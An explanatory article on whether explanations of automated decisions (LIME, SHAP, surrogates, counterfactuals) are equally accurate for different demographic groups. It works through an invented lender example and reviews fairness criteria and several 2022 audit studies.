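# Fair explanations of automated decisions: accuracy, transparency and fairness as requirements on the explanation itself

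## What is an explanation of an automated decision, and what do fairness criteria measure?

Explanation fairness is the requirement that the explanations people receive for automated decisions be fair, whether or not the decisions themselves are. Hospitals, universities, courts and lenders use machine-learning models to help decide who gets treatment, admission, bail or credit. Many have too many parameters for anyone to follow, or belong to companies that keep them secret. Researchers have therefore developed methods that probe a trained model from outside and produce an account of its behaviour, called a post-hoc explanation.

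Two papers from 2022 examine whether such explanations serve everyone equally well. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues) compares how closely explanations match a model's behaviour for different demographic groups. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues) gives a hypothetical medical example in which a diagnostic model relies on irrelevant details such as the name of the hospital. For male patients, the explanations are accurate, so doctors notice the problem and use their own judgement. For female patients, the explanations wrongly point to fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the model and make more mistakes. The model is equally flawed for both sexes, so the extra harm to women comes from the explanations.

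### A lender and its model

A small invented lender is enough to introduce the main kinds of explanation and the main fairness criteria. The lender scores applicants on annual income, existing debt and postcode. The applicants come in equal numbers from two groups, A and B, which differ in a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as sex or race on which the law or ethics forbids discrimination. The model does not receive that attribute. With money in thousands of pounds, it computes:

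score = 35 + income − debt, less a further 12 for anyone who lives in Northside and owes more than £10,000

The lender approves scores of 50 and above. The average applicant earns £40,000 and owes £10,000. Half of all applicants live in Northside, half owe more than £10,000, and the three inputs vary independently, so the average score is 62. Four in five members of group B live in Northside, compared with one in five members of group A. Postcode is therefore a proxy, an input that carries information about the protected attribute.

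Ana belongs to group B, earns £30,000, owes £14,000 and lives in Northside. Her score is 35 + 30 − 14 − 12 = 39, and the lender refuses her. This model is small enough that a reader can check every explanation of Ana's refusal against the calculation, whereas a real scoring model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways nobody can write down.

### Four ways to explain one refusal

A surrogate is a simple model that people can read in place of the complex model it was trained to imitate. An analyst who studied this lender's decisions might arrive at the rule "approve anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least £15,000". The rule matches the lender's decision for everybody outside Northside and for everybody who owes £10,000 or less, but not for Ana, whose income exceeds her debt by £16,000. Such a rule is a global surrogate because it covers all applicants. The decision trees in *Interpreting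 Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) are also global surrogates. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) argues for a local surrogate, which imitates the model only in the region around one person. A straight line that fits the whole model badly can still fit it well in a small enough region.

A local surrogate can also yield a feature attribution, which is a list of numbers for how much each input contributed to a prediction. The best-known method of this type is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. Applied to Ana, it works roughly as follows. LIME generates many fictitious applicants by altering her details and obtains the model's score for each. It then weights each fictitious applicant z by a number π(z) that shrinks as z becomes less like Ana. Finally it looks for the linear formula g that minimises

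Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the model's score, subject to a limit on how many inputs g may use. The weights in g are the explanation. If the neighbourhood is narrow enough to contain only debts above £10,000, the fit is exact: each extra £1,000 of income adds a point, each extra £1,000 of debt removes one, and living in Northside removes 12. In a wider neighbourhood that takes in smaller debts, no straight line can follow the sudden penalty at £10,000, and the weights shift. The result depends on a setting that Ana would never see.

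SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), computes attributions differently. It starts from the average score, 62, which is the best guess for an applicant about whom nothing is known. It then reveals Ana's inputs one at a time and records how much each changes the expected score. Her income is £10,000 below average, which lowers the expected score by 10 points regardless of the order in which the inputs are revealed. Her debt is £4,000 above average, which directly lowers it by 4 points.

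The order of the inputs affects how the Northside penalty is divided between debt and postcode. A quarter of applicants incur the penalty, so its expected size is 3 points before anything is known about Ana. If her debt comes first, the expected penalty rises by 3 points to 6, because half of all such borrowers live in Northside, and her postcode then adds the other 6 points to make 12. If her postcode comes first, the shares are reversed. SHAP averages over all orders, so debt and postcode get 4.5 points each. The SHAP values are −10 for income, −8.5 for debt and −4.5 for postcode. They add up to −23, which is Ana's score minus the average score.

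Exact SHAP values always add up this way. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions of this additive form, only SHAP has this property, gives an absent input zero, and never gives an input a smaller number when its contribution grows. Other methods can still correctly answer other questions Ana might have. A narrow LIME fit puts the effect of her postcode at 12 points and SHAP puts it at 4.5, and both are correct. The LIME figure is the change if she alone moved house, while the SHAP figure is her postcode's share of the difference between her and the average applicant. Someone who receives either list without being told which comparison it uses can easily misread it.

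A counterfactual explanation leaves the workings of the model aside and describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it with the recipient in mind. They wanted an explanation to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. Several counterfactuals are true of Ana. With £4,000 less debt she would have scored 55, with £11,000 more income 50, and with an address outside Northside 51. Wachter and colleagues regard the smallest change as the ideal, but they add that several different ones may be more useful, since the relevance of a change depends on whether the person can make it. The choice also affects what Ana learns. If the lender mentions only her debt, she has useful advice and no idea that her postcode mattered.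 (The changes that would turn a refusal into an approval, and what they cost the applicant, go by the name of recourse.)

The lender could also send a written justification, a few sentences produced by an employee, a template or a language model. It might read, "Your income is too low for your current level of debt." Ana would probably find this convincing, but her income and debt alone give her a passing score of 51. The penalty tied to her postcode took her below the pass mark.

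### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. For a surrogate, Balagopalan and colleagues use the standard definition:

fidelity = (1/N) Σ L(B(xᵢ), E(xᵢ))

Here B(xᵢ) is the model's output for person i, E(xᵢ) is the surrogate's, and L is a measure of agreement. In the simplest version, L is 1 if the two decisions match and 0 if they differ, so fidelity is the share of people for whom they match. If the £15,000 rule reproduces the lender's decision for 1,750 of 2,000 applicants, its fidelity is 87.5%. Fidelity measures agreement with the model, not with real outcomes, so a surrogate with perfect fidelity should repeat all the model's mistakes.

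An attribution does not produce decisions, so its fidelity has to be tested differently. Dai and colleagues make small random changes to the inputs that an explanation ranks as unimportant and measure how much the prediction changes. A large change means that those inputs affect the prediction more than the explanation indicates.

An explanation can match a model's decisions without giving the model's reasons. Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), points out that a surrogate can agree almost perfectly with a model while using completely different inputs. The rule "refuse members of group B who owe more than £10,000" would reproduce many of this lender's refusals, because most of group B lives in Northside. But the model has no access to group membership, so anyone who took the rule for the model's reasoning would wrongly accuse the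 lender of using group membership directly.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it matches what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing it with faithfulness, their term for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but the highlights would not show how it reached any answer. Users' approval of an explanation, or their success at a task when using it, therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood the model would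 not need the explanation.

Plausible explanations may still tend to be faithful in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness in explanations that language models wrote, although the sample was small and another language model scored the plausibility. This correlation doesn't help Ana much, because her letter is plausible but leaves out the decisive fact.

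Jacovi and Goldberg also consider perfect faithfulness an unrealistic standard. An explanation simpler than the model must lose some information, so they propose asking how faithful the explanation is and for which inputs.

### What the fairness criteria measure

The usual criteria of fairness in machine learning concern decisions. Suppose that 1,000 people from each group apply to the lender, and that we know who would repay. (A real lender does not know this about the people it refuses.)

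| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 700 |
| Approvals among them | 720 (90%) | 540 (77%) |
| Would default | 200 | 300 |
| Approvals among them | 40 (20%) | 60 (20%) |
| All approvals | 760 (76%) | 600 (60%) |

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in each group. The lender's approval rates differ by 16 percentage points, which is its demographic parity gap. Hardt, Price and Srebro object in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) that a lender could satisfy this criterion by approving creditworthy people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates matched.

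Equalized odds requires the groups to have equal approval rates among people who would repay, and equal approval rates among people who would default. The lender meets the second requirement because it approves 20% of the people who would default in each group. It fails the first because it approves 90% of the people who would repay in one group and 77% in the other.

A lender can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other. If the lender raised its approvals among creditworthy members of group B to 90%, it would approve 630 of them along with 60 defaulters, or 69% of the group. Equalized odds would then hold, but a parity gap of 7 points would remain because the two groups repay at different rates. Anyone who calls the lender fair or unfair therefore has to say which criterion they mean.

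Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) require that similar people receive similar treatment, and they use a public, task-specific measure of distance to define who is similar. An applicant with Ana's finances and an address outside Northside scores 51 and gets the loan. Under this criterion, that is unfair to Ana unless the measure treats postcode as a legitimate difference between borrowers.

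Counterfactual fairness, defined by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to a different group. If group B lives in Northside because of segregated housing, then Ana, as a member of group A, would probably have lived elsewhere and got her loan, so the lender fails the test. The result depends on a causal model of how group membership affects people's lives, and *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that analysts must first choose which alternative worlds to consider. Despite its name, counterfactual fairness is not a kind of explanation. It changes a person's group and whatever that change would affect, while a counterfactual explanation changes a few inputs and holds the others constant.

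Withholding group membership from the model does not help, because the postcode allows the model to recover it. Hardt and colleagues dismiss this approach, "fairness through unawareness", because other inputs can reveal the information withheld.

### The requirement on the explanation

None of the four fairness criteria refers to explanations, so a lender could satisfy all of them while sending accurate explanations to group A and misleading ones to group B. The requirements on the explanation itself are accuracy, transparency and fairness.

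The explanation must be accurate, which means high fidelity to the model. Plausibility is no substitute, as Ana's letter shows.

An explanation must make clear what it is based on and what it omits. A SHAP list must include the average against which it measures each input, and a counterfactual must make clear that other changes would also have altered the decision. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that LIME can estimate its own faithfulness in each case and that users could see this estimate. Balagopalan and colleagues want users to know when fidelity differs between groups.

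An explanation must also meet a stated fairness criterion. Balagopalan and colleagues' criterion is that "Explanation quality should not depend on group membership." The £15,000 rule fails it if the 87.5% average consists of 95% for group A and 80% for group B. We should expect such a gap when the rule's errors all fall on indebted residents of Northside, and Balagopalan and colleagues measured similar gaps on real data. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) instead asks that similar individuals, and people from different groups, receive comparable counterfactuals, which also means considering how difficult the suggested changes would be for them. As with loans, the criterion has to be stated because an explanation can satisfy one and fail another.

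An explanation can meet one of the requirements of accuracy, transparency and fairness without meeting the others. A surrogate that matched the system's decisions for only 60% of the people in each group would treat the groups equally but be of little use to either. The £15,000 rule, published with its two fidelity figures, would be transparent but still less accurate for group B.

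## How does demanding fair explanations differ from using explanations to find unfairness?

Much of the research that connects explanations with fairness uses explanations to check whether a model discriminates. The quality of the explanation then matters only as far as it helps the auditor. Dai and colleagues separate this work from their own by distinguishing whether an explanation accurately portrays the model's fairness from whether the explanation method works equally well for all groups. Other researchers ask whether the model's reasons are the same for every group. These three questions can have different answers for the same lender.

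### Three questions about one lender

The £15,000 rule from the previous section has a fidelity of 95% for group A and 80% for group B. All its errors are wrongful approvals, so it approves 81% of group A and 80% of group B, while the lender approves 76% and 60%. An auditor who studied the rule instead of the lender would find a demographic parity gap of 1 point instead of 16. The rule is therefore less accurate for group B and also hides the lender's unfairness.

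Those two faults need not occur together. Suppose a surrogate matches the lender's decisions for 90% of each group, but its errors are all wrongful refusals in group A and wrongful approvals in group B. It approves 66% of group A and 70% of group B, so the lender appears to favour group B when it actually favours group A by 16 points. A surrogate with fidelities of 95% for group A and 80% for group B would show the true gap if its wrongful approvals and refusals cancelled out within each group. An auditor could safely use it to measure the gap, even though it would be wrong about members of group B four times as often as members of group A.

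Whether the model's reasons are fair is a separate question. This lender applies one formula to everybody, but the Northside penalty falls mostly on group B. If half the people in each group owe more than £10,000, wherever they live, the penalty applies to 10% of group A and 40% of group B. It takes an average of 1.2 points from each member of group A and 4.8 from each member of group B. Accurate explanations would therefore cite the penalty four times as often in group B, and explanations that cited it equally often in both groups would be false. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) proposes a test for such differences that compares the reasons behind a model's predictions across groups.

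The table below combines the fairness of the model with that of the explanation. A model counts as fair here if it comes close to demographic parity, and an explanation counts as fair if it is equally accurate for both groups. Without the Northside penalty, the lender's decisions would match the £15,000 rule, and the gap would be only 1 point.

| | Fair explanation | Unfair explanation |
|---|---|---|
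| **Fair model** | The lender has dropped the penalty. Each refused applicant learns how far their income minus debt fell short of £15,000. | The lender has dropped the penalty, but its letters still follow the old formula. Refused Northside residents with large debts read that their address cost them 12 points. Most of them belong to group B. |
| **Unfair model** | The lender keeps the penalty and sends each refused applicant the full calculation. Ana learns that her address cost her the loan. | The lender keeps the penalty and tells all refused applicants that their income was too low for their debt. This is true for 79% of those refused in group A and 50% in group B. |

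The percentages in the last cell come from the fidelity figures. Of 1,000 applicants in each group, the lender refuses 240 from group A and 400 from group B. It refuses 50 of those in group A and 200 of those in group B only because of the penalty.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) describes unfair explanations of both fair and unfair models. When the model is fair, unequal fidelity can lead people to trust its predictions more for some groups than for others, so the groups benefit unequally. When the model is unfair, explanations can hide discrimination. The remaining problem case is an unfair model with fair explanations. Requirements on explanations don't make the model's decisions fair, so Ana has an accurate account of her refusal but still has no loan.

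### Explanations as a diagnostic tool

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, show what a diagnostic explanation looks like. They use Shapley values, the same averages as SHAP, but divide up the whole model's demographic parity gap instead of one person's prediction. For a model with output f(x) and a protected attribute a, coded 0 or 1, they define

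g(x, a) = f(x) · (−1)ᵃ / p(a)

where p(a) is the share of people with that value of the attribute. The model's outputs count as positive for one group and negative for the other. Dividing by p(a) corrects for the size of the groups, so the average of g over everybody is the average output for group 0 minus the average output for group 1. Begley and colleagues compute Shapley values for g and average them over the population. The results add up to the gap.

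For the invented lender's scores, the method would explain why group B scores 3.6 points lower on average. If the groups have the same incomes and debts, it assigns all 3.6 points to postcode and none to debt. SHAP split the penalty in Ana's own score equally between postcode and debt. An auditor needs the group result, but Ana may want the one for her own score. Begley and colleagues regard the values for individuals as less relevant, because group criteria concern averages. Their explanation isn't addressed to any applicant, so nobody can ask whether it serves Ana as well as it serves a member of group A.

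One test of the method used Adult, a set of US census records from which models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Retraining a model until its output no longer depended on sex left more than 98% of its predictions unchanged and reduced the parity gap between the sexes only from 0.193 to 0.184. The contribution of sex dropped to zero, while those of marital status and household relationship rose. An auditor who checked only the importance of sex would have thought the problem solved. The sum of the contributions correctly showed that the gap remained, since the sum can shrink only if the gap does. An individual contribution can shrink without the gap shrinking, because retraining can shift it to other inputs.

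*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) applies a similar decomposition to the same census records, but to the gap in true positive rates. The true positive rate, the share of actual high earners whom the model identifies as such, was about 24 percentage points higher for men than for women. Converted into points, the Shapley contributions to this gap were about 22 from age, 14 from weekly working hours and 3 from education (too small to distinguish from zero), while marital status reduced it by 15. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues note that such contributions can cancel out completely, so a model with no overall gap may still contain large offsetting differences.

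Marital status widened the gap in one study and narrowed it in the other. The studies used different criteria and gave their models different inputs, so the results do not contradict each other. The finding that "marital status causes the unfairness" is therefore incomplete until the auditor names the criterion and the model.

Both methods start from known groups. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2023), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, search for groups that an auditor might not think to check, including combinations of race, sex and age. For each input and each subgroup they measure

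disparity = | average importance in the subgroup − average importance in the whole dataset |

and their algorithm looks for the subgroup with the largest value. On COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend, it found that the number of prior offences mattered much more for a subgroup made up largely of Native American and African American men. The subgroup was about 9% of the training data. The model was about 1% less accurate for it, with a false positive rate about 1% higher. A separate model for the subgroup raised accuracy by 7% and cut the false positive rate by 7.5%. Removing prior offences from the original model reduced the disparity in fairness moderately, but noticeably harmed its performance. Chang and colleagues also suggest investigating whether the police treat these men differently, which could distort the record of prior offences itself.

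They say they measure the size of differences between explanations and not the quality of the explanations, which Dai and colleagues studied. They also warn that a large disparity is a reason to investigate and does not prove bias. But using these disparities to look for bias depends on the quality of the explanations. If an explanation method is less accurate for a small subgroup, it may show a difference in the model's reasons where none exists. Their own results give some cause for concern. With the same type of model on COMPAS, the largest disparity under both LIME and SHAP was in the importance of age, but it was for a mainly Native American subgroup under LIME and a mainly Asian American one under SHAP.

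Even a correct diagnosis does not settle what to do. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, distinguish bias that arises in the system from inequality in society that the system accurately reflects. Their example is an Austrian employment service whose algorithm sorted job seekers by their chances of finding work and offered support only to the middle band. The algorithm counted being a woman as a disadvantage. If women did have worse chances, an explanation that revealed this factor would describe the labour market correctly, and part of the remedy would lie outside the software. Fahimi and colleagues add that the diagnosis is useful only if someone provides the explanations and the recipients have the resources to act on them.

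### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, examined what researchers expect explanations to do for fairness. They searched Scopus and a preprint server for articles from 2016 onwards that combined terms for explanation, fairness and AI. The search ended in September 2022 and produced 1,003 records, of which they kept the 122 that made explicit claims about how explanations and fairness relate. They then followed those articles' references and citations, which brought the total to 175, and sorted the claims into seven types.

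| Claim: explanations... | Caveats from Deck and colleagues |
|---|---|
| make AI fairer in some general sense | Auditors can check many fairness criteria from decisions alone, and a fully transparent model can still be unfair. |
| let people report whether a model is fair | Low importance for a protected attribute does not establish equal outcomes, because proxies can replace it and groups can differ in their base rates. Developers choose what to show, and some methods are easy to manipulate. |
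| let people trace the sources of unfairness | The result depends on prior assumptions about what counts as discrimination, which people are similar and what causes what. |
| help people reduce unfairness | Suppressing a protected attribute can harm a minority if the same input, such as a test score, predicts differently for different groups. |
| inform people's judgement of fairness | Auditors may not need explanations, researchers know little about what affected people need, and providers have an incentive to choose explanations that reveal least. |
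| make people see decisions as fairer | People's ratings depend heavily on whether they got the outcome they wanted. Perceptions should be correct, which sometimes means negative. |
| let people apply their own ideas of fairness | LIME and SHAP may not give the cues that people need, and a human reviewer may simply approve what the model recommends. |

The seven claims in the survey by Deck and colleagues do not include the claim that explanations should themselves be fair. They raise that possibility when discussing the sources of unfairness, where they cite Dai and colleagues and Balagopalan and colleagues and call such analysis underappreciated. Both papers appeared in 2022, shortly before the survey's search ended, which partly explains the omission. The survey is therefore better evidence of how researchers saw the subject until then than of how they see it now. It also catalogues claims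 without measuring how often explanations deliver the claimed benefits.

Deck and colleagues found that many claims were vague, lacked a moral reason for the kind of fairness pursued, or overstated what the methods could provide. They ask researchers to specify the kind of explanation, the kind of fairness, how the explanation leads to that fairness, and who benefits. A demand for fair explanations should meet the same standard, which requires saying why people should receive explanations at all.

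### Why explanations should be fair in their own right

One reason to demand fair explanations is that people make better decisions with good ones. Dai and colleagues rely on this in their example of doctors who trust a flawed model more for women than for men, and so give women worse diagnoses. The argument directly supports equality between groups, but in diagnoses rather than in explanations. If the model made more mistakes about women, doctors might need more accurate explanations for women than for men to make the final error rates equal. The argument could therefore justify unequal explanations that favour the group the model serves worse. It doesn't apply where nobody acts on the explanation, as when a lender refuses applicants automatically and ignores appeals.

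Explanations also allow people to contest decisions. Suppose the lender tells everyone that their income was too low for their debt. In group B, 200 people per 1,000 applicants have grounds to complain about the penalty, which the letter doesn't mention, compared with 50 in group A. Each of them has a claim to an accurate letter, regardless of what happens to others. The difference between the groups also matters because appeals correct mistaken decisions, so a group that gets less accurate letters will probably have fewer of these decisions corrected.

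Individuals cannot enforce this requirement alone. Deck and colleagues cite Le Merrer and Trédan's formal result that a person who sees only one explanation, and has no direct access to the model, cannot detect that the explanation is untruthful. Ana could compare her letter with other people's, but a regulator with access to the model could detect untruthful explanations far more reliably. In a more public version of the argument, the philosopher Seth Lazar holds that the public must be able to know how those in power govern and to challenge them if need be, according to MINT Lab's summary, *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*. This supports publishing how a system works, and perhaps how accurate its explanations are for each group, even if every individual is satisfied with their letter.

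A third argument comes from organisational psychology, where Jerald Greenberg and later Jason Colquitt treated the way an organisation explains its decisions as a distinct part of fairness. Deck and colleagues adopt Colquitt's division, in which distributive fairness concerns the outcome, procedural fairness the process, and informational fairness the communication that accompanies a decision. A demand for fair explanations relies on this division, under which a refused applicant can have a grievance about the letter explaining the refusal even if the refusal was correct and the process sound.

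Psychologists usually measure informational fairness by asking people how they feel they were treated, which limits what the argument can support. Some experiments that Deck and colleagues review found that explanations improved these ratings, while another found no effect. They also cite evidence that offering an explanation can increase trust even if the explanation is empty or manipulative. Two groups could therefore be equally satisfied with explanations that differ greatly in accuracy. Informational fairness also requires only that each person get adequate information, not that everyone's information be equally good.

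Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases a right to explanation on an interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt one's behaviour to their rules. Vredenburgh argues that this ability is especially important in hierarchical institutions that people cannot simply avoid, and that opaque decisions seriously threaten it. People therefore need explanations of the rules, covering both what caused a decision and what is supposed to justify it, and Vredenburgh argues that institutions can provide these without an unreasonable burden. Ana's letter provides neither kind of explanation, because it conceals the rule that led to her refusal and leaves her unable to ask what justifies that rule.

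A right of this kind sets a minimum for everyone. If self-advocacy required explanations to be 90% accurate, fidelities of 99% for group A and 92% for group B would violate nobody's right, despite the 7-point gap. Fidelities of 95% and 80% would violate the right in group B because 80% is too low, and the violation would remain if group A's fidelity were also 80%. The existence of the right is also disputed. *No right to an explanation* argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, and specifically rejects a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision.

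*Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (Leben, 2023) gives a narrower account of what institutions owe. A lender that refuses credit blocks a person's access to basic goods such as housing, so it must show that the refusal was justified. Leben assumes that unequal treatment is fair only if it depends on what people could plausibly control. The lender can therefore offer two kinds of counterfactual as evidence. Positive evidence shows that a change within the applicant's control would have led to approval, and negative evidence shows that changing an irrelevant characteristic, such as race or sex, would not have.

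Ana's case passes the positive test, since £4,000 less debt would have got her the loan. The negative test is harder, because changing only her group membership would not have changed the model's decision, but a different postcode would have got her approved. Leben answers a common objection to counterfactuals about race by proposing to vary the features that most closely predict race. For this lender that feature is postcode, so the explanation is evidence that the refusal was unfair. A lender free to choose which characteristics to test would be tempted to leave out postcode, so Leben requires it to justify its choice.

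Leben does not think that lenders owe people feature attributions or recourse. A SHAP value of −8.5 for debt does not show how much less debt would have been enough for approval. Advice about future applications is a benefit, and a lender that has shown that its refusal was fair has no duty to give the applicant further benefits. Under this view, a lender could give two groups equally good evidence about past decisions but very unequal advice about what to do next without breaching any duty.

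Leben's account concerns fairness to individuals and does not by itself require equally good explanations for different groups. Leben even mentions, without endorsing it, the option of giving evidence of non-discrimination to historically disadvantaged groups but not to privileged ones. However, the account's underlying principle can be extended to explanations. Lenders also distribute accurate explanations, and people do not control which group they belong to, so a lender that gave group B less accurate explanations would have to justify the difference. The lender might reply that the £15,000 rule is wrong only for Northside residents who owe more than £10,000, and that people can control their debts. But that would not justify giving an accurate explanation to only one of two people who have identical debts and incomes but live on opposite sides of the Northside boundary.

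## Are explanations equally accurate for every group?

The £15,000 rule matches the fictional lender's decisions for 95% of group A and 80% of group B. Two 2022 studies, by Balagopalan et al. and Dai et al., found such differences in explanations of models trained on real data. The size of the differences varied with the model, the explanation method and the measure of quality. The two studies' results for SHAP seem to contradict each other.

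### Two fidelity gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues summarise the differences between groups in two numbers. Let F be the fidelity of an explanation method over everybody and Fⱼ its fidelity within group j. The maximum fidelity gap from average is

Δ = maxⱼ (F − Fⱼ)

It measures how far the average overstates the quality of explanations for the worst-served group. The mean fidelity gap amongst subgroups is the average difference over all pairs of the G groups:

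Δgroup = 2 / (G(G − 1)) · Σ |Fₖ − Fⱼ|

The £15,000 rule shows how the two numbers behave when the groups differ in size.

| Applicants in A and B | Average fidelity | Gap from average | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 87.5% | 7.5 points | 15 points |
| 1,800 and 200 | 93.5% | 13.5 points | 15 points |
| 200 and 1,800 | 81.5% | 1.5 points | 15 points |

The rule's fidelity for group B is equally low in every row. But if most applicants belong to group B, the average is close to B's own fidelity, and the gap from average almost disappears. The gap between groups can shrink when another group is added. Suppose 1,000 people from a third group also apply, and the rule matches the lender's decisions for 95% of them. The three pairwise differences are then 15, 15 and 0 points, so their mean falls to 10 although nothing has changed for group B. Auditors can avoid both problems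 by publishing the fidelity for each group.

Both gaps also depend on how the auditor scores agreement. Balagopalan and colleagues used three scores. Accuracy is the share of decisions on which the surrogate and the model match. AUROC, which does not depend on the pass mark, is the probability that the surrogate ranks a random person the model accepts above a random person it rejects. Mean error is the average of the surrogate's output minus the model's, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel. This score determines whether the surrogate shows the model's true demographic parity gap.

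### An audit of four datasets

Balagopalan and colleagues used four datasets to predict whether people in census records earn over $50,000, whether law students will pass the bar exam, whether intensive-care patients will die, and whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They compared the two sexes in the census and hospital data, five racial groups among the law students, and two racial groups among the defendants. For each dataset they trained a small neural network and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as the lender's formula does. Neither model received the attribute being compared (sex or race).

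They explained each model with LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates: a shallow decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. They tested the explanations on the 10% of each dataset they had set aside, and ran everything five times. The table gives the results for LIME, with accuracy as the score.

| Dataset | Model | Worst group below average (points) | Mean gap between groups (points) |
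|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Logistic regression | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| | Neural network | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Law students | Logistic regression | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| | Neural network | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Intensive care | Logistic regression | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| | Neural network | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Defendants | Logistic regression | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| | Neural network | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The gaps are far smaller for logistic regression, probably because LIME fits a straight line and a logistic regression is close to one. Even for neural networks, the gaps are large in only two of the four datasets. Among the law students, the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below average. The average difference between two groups was only 12.2 points, because most of the ten pairs do not include that group.

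The census figures also imply that LIME's explanations were less accurate for men than for women. With two groups, the less accurately explained group's gap from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the people. Since 6.9 is about a third of 20.6, the sex with the more accurate explanations must make up about a third of the records, and women are the smaller group in this dataset.

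The size of the gap depended on the explanation method as well as the model. For the same census network, the gap between the sexes was 2.4 points with the additive model and 3.4 with the decision tree. Across all datasets, the worst group was at most 13.5 points below average with the global surrogates, and the groups were at most 7.4 points apart.

The choice of score mattered just as much. LIME's gap between the sexes on the census network was 20.6 points in accuracy but only 3.0 in AUROC. LIME therefore ranked people in nearly the right order for both sexes, but put many more men than women on the wrong side of the cut-off. For the decision tree that imitated the intensive-care logistic regression, the gap was smaller in accuracy (1.2 points) than in AUROC (8.1 points). The regression predicted survival for about 96% of patients, so a surrogate that predicted survival for everyone would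 match it about 96% of the time, and accuracy could hardly detect a gap.

The majority group sometimes gets the least accurate explanations. Balagopalan and colleagues compared groups across 16 combinations of dataset, model and global surrogate. Explanations were least accurate for the majority in seven combinations, for the minority in six, and for one of the middle-sized racial groups in three. In four of the seven cases where the majority fared worst, the accuracy gap was under one point, so the order may mean little. Still, an auditor who checks only minorities could miss a real gap, as the census result for men shows.

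Balagopalan and colleagues report that many of the gaps are statistically significant, but their test is easy to pass because it only measures whether the gap exceeds zero in five runs. The gap between groups is an absolute value, so it can't be negative, and five runs with any gap, however small, give a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference.) Two random halves of a single group would usually pass this test too. The size of a gap and its variation between runs are better evidence. The census gap of 20.6 points had a standard deviation of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The law-student gap of 21.4 points is less certain, because it had a standard deviation of 4.4 and came from a test set of about 2,000 people split unevenly among five groups.

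### Beyond fidelity

Dai and colleagues measured four properties of explanations, including fidelity, which they measured in two ways. They used datasets on German borrowers, Portuguese school students and US defendants (COMPAS), comparing the sexes among the borrowers and students and racial groups among the defendants. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each dataset and explained the models with six attribution methods. LIME, SHAP and MAPLE fit simple local models. Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients use the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as each input changes.

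| Property | Measure | Significant differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (ground truth) | Share of the explanation's top five inputs that are also among the model's five largest weights; logistic regression only | 2 of 18 |
| Fidelity (prediction gap) | Average change in the prediction after adding noise to all inputs outside the explanation's top five | 11 of 36 |
| Stability | Average change in the explanation after adding a little noise to all inputs | 5 of 36 |
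| Consistency | Average change in the explanation when the method runs again on the same person | 1 of 36 |
| Sparsity | Number of inputs with an importance above 0.01 | 11 of 36 |

In symbols, with h for the model's predicted probability, E for the explanation and x̃ for the altered person,

prediction gap = average of |h(x) − h(x̃)|

instability = average of ‖E(x) − E(x̃)‖₁

where ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute changes in all the attributions. Lower values are better for both. Consistency uses the same distance as instability but leaves the person unaltered and changes only the method's random seed.

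Thirty of the 162 tests (18.5%) showed a significant difference. Neural networks accounted for seven of the 11 differences in prediction gap and three of the five in stability.

Some of these differences are more worrying than others. Dai and colleagues regard a difference in fidelity or consistency as a fault in the explanation method. A difference in stability may come from the model instead. A difference in sparsity may be accurate, because a model can use more inputs for one group than for another, and forcing the explanations to the same length would then make them less faithful. Leaving out stability and sparsity reduces the total to 14 significant results in 90 tests.

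There is also a statistical reason to treat the 18.5% figure with caution. Dai and colleagues split each dataset at random five times, training on 80% and testing on 20% each time. Each statistical test compares five averages for one group with five for the other. Any two of the training sets share about 80% of their people, so the five runs are far from independent, and a peculiarity of the dataset could appear in all of them. The statistical tests therefore show whether a gap would probably recur if someone split the same dataset again, which is weaker than showing that it would recur among new borrowers or defendants.

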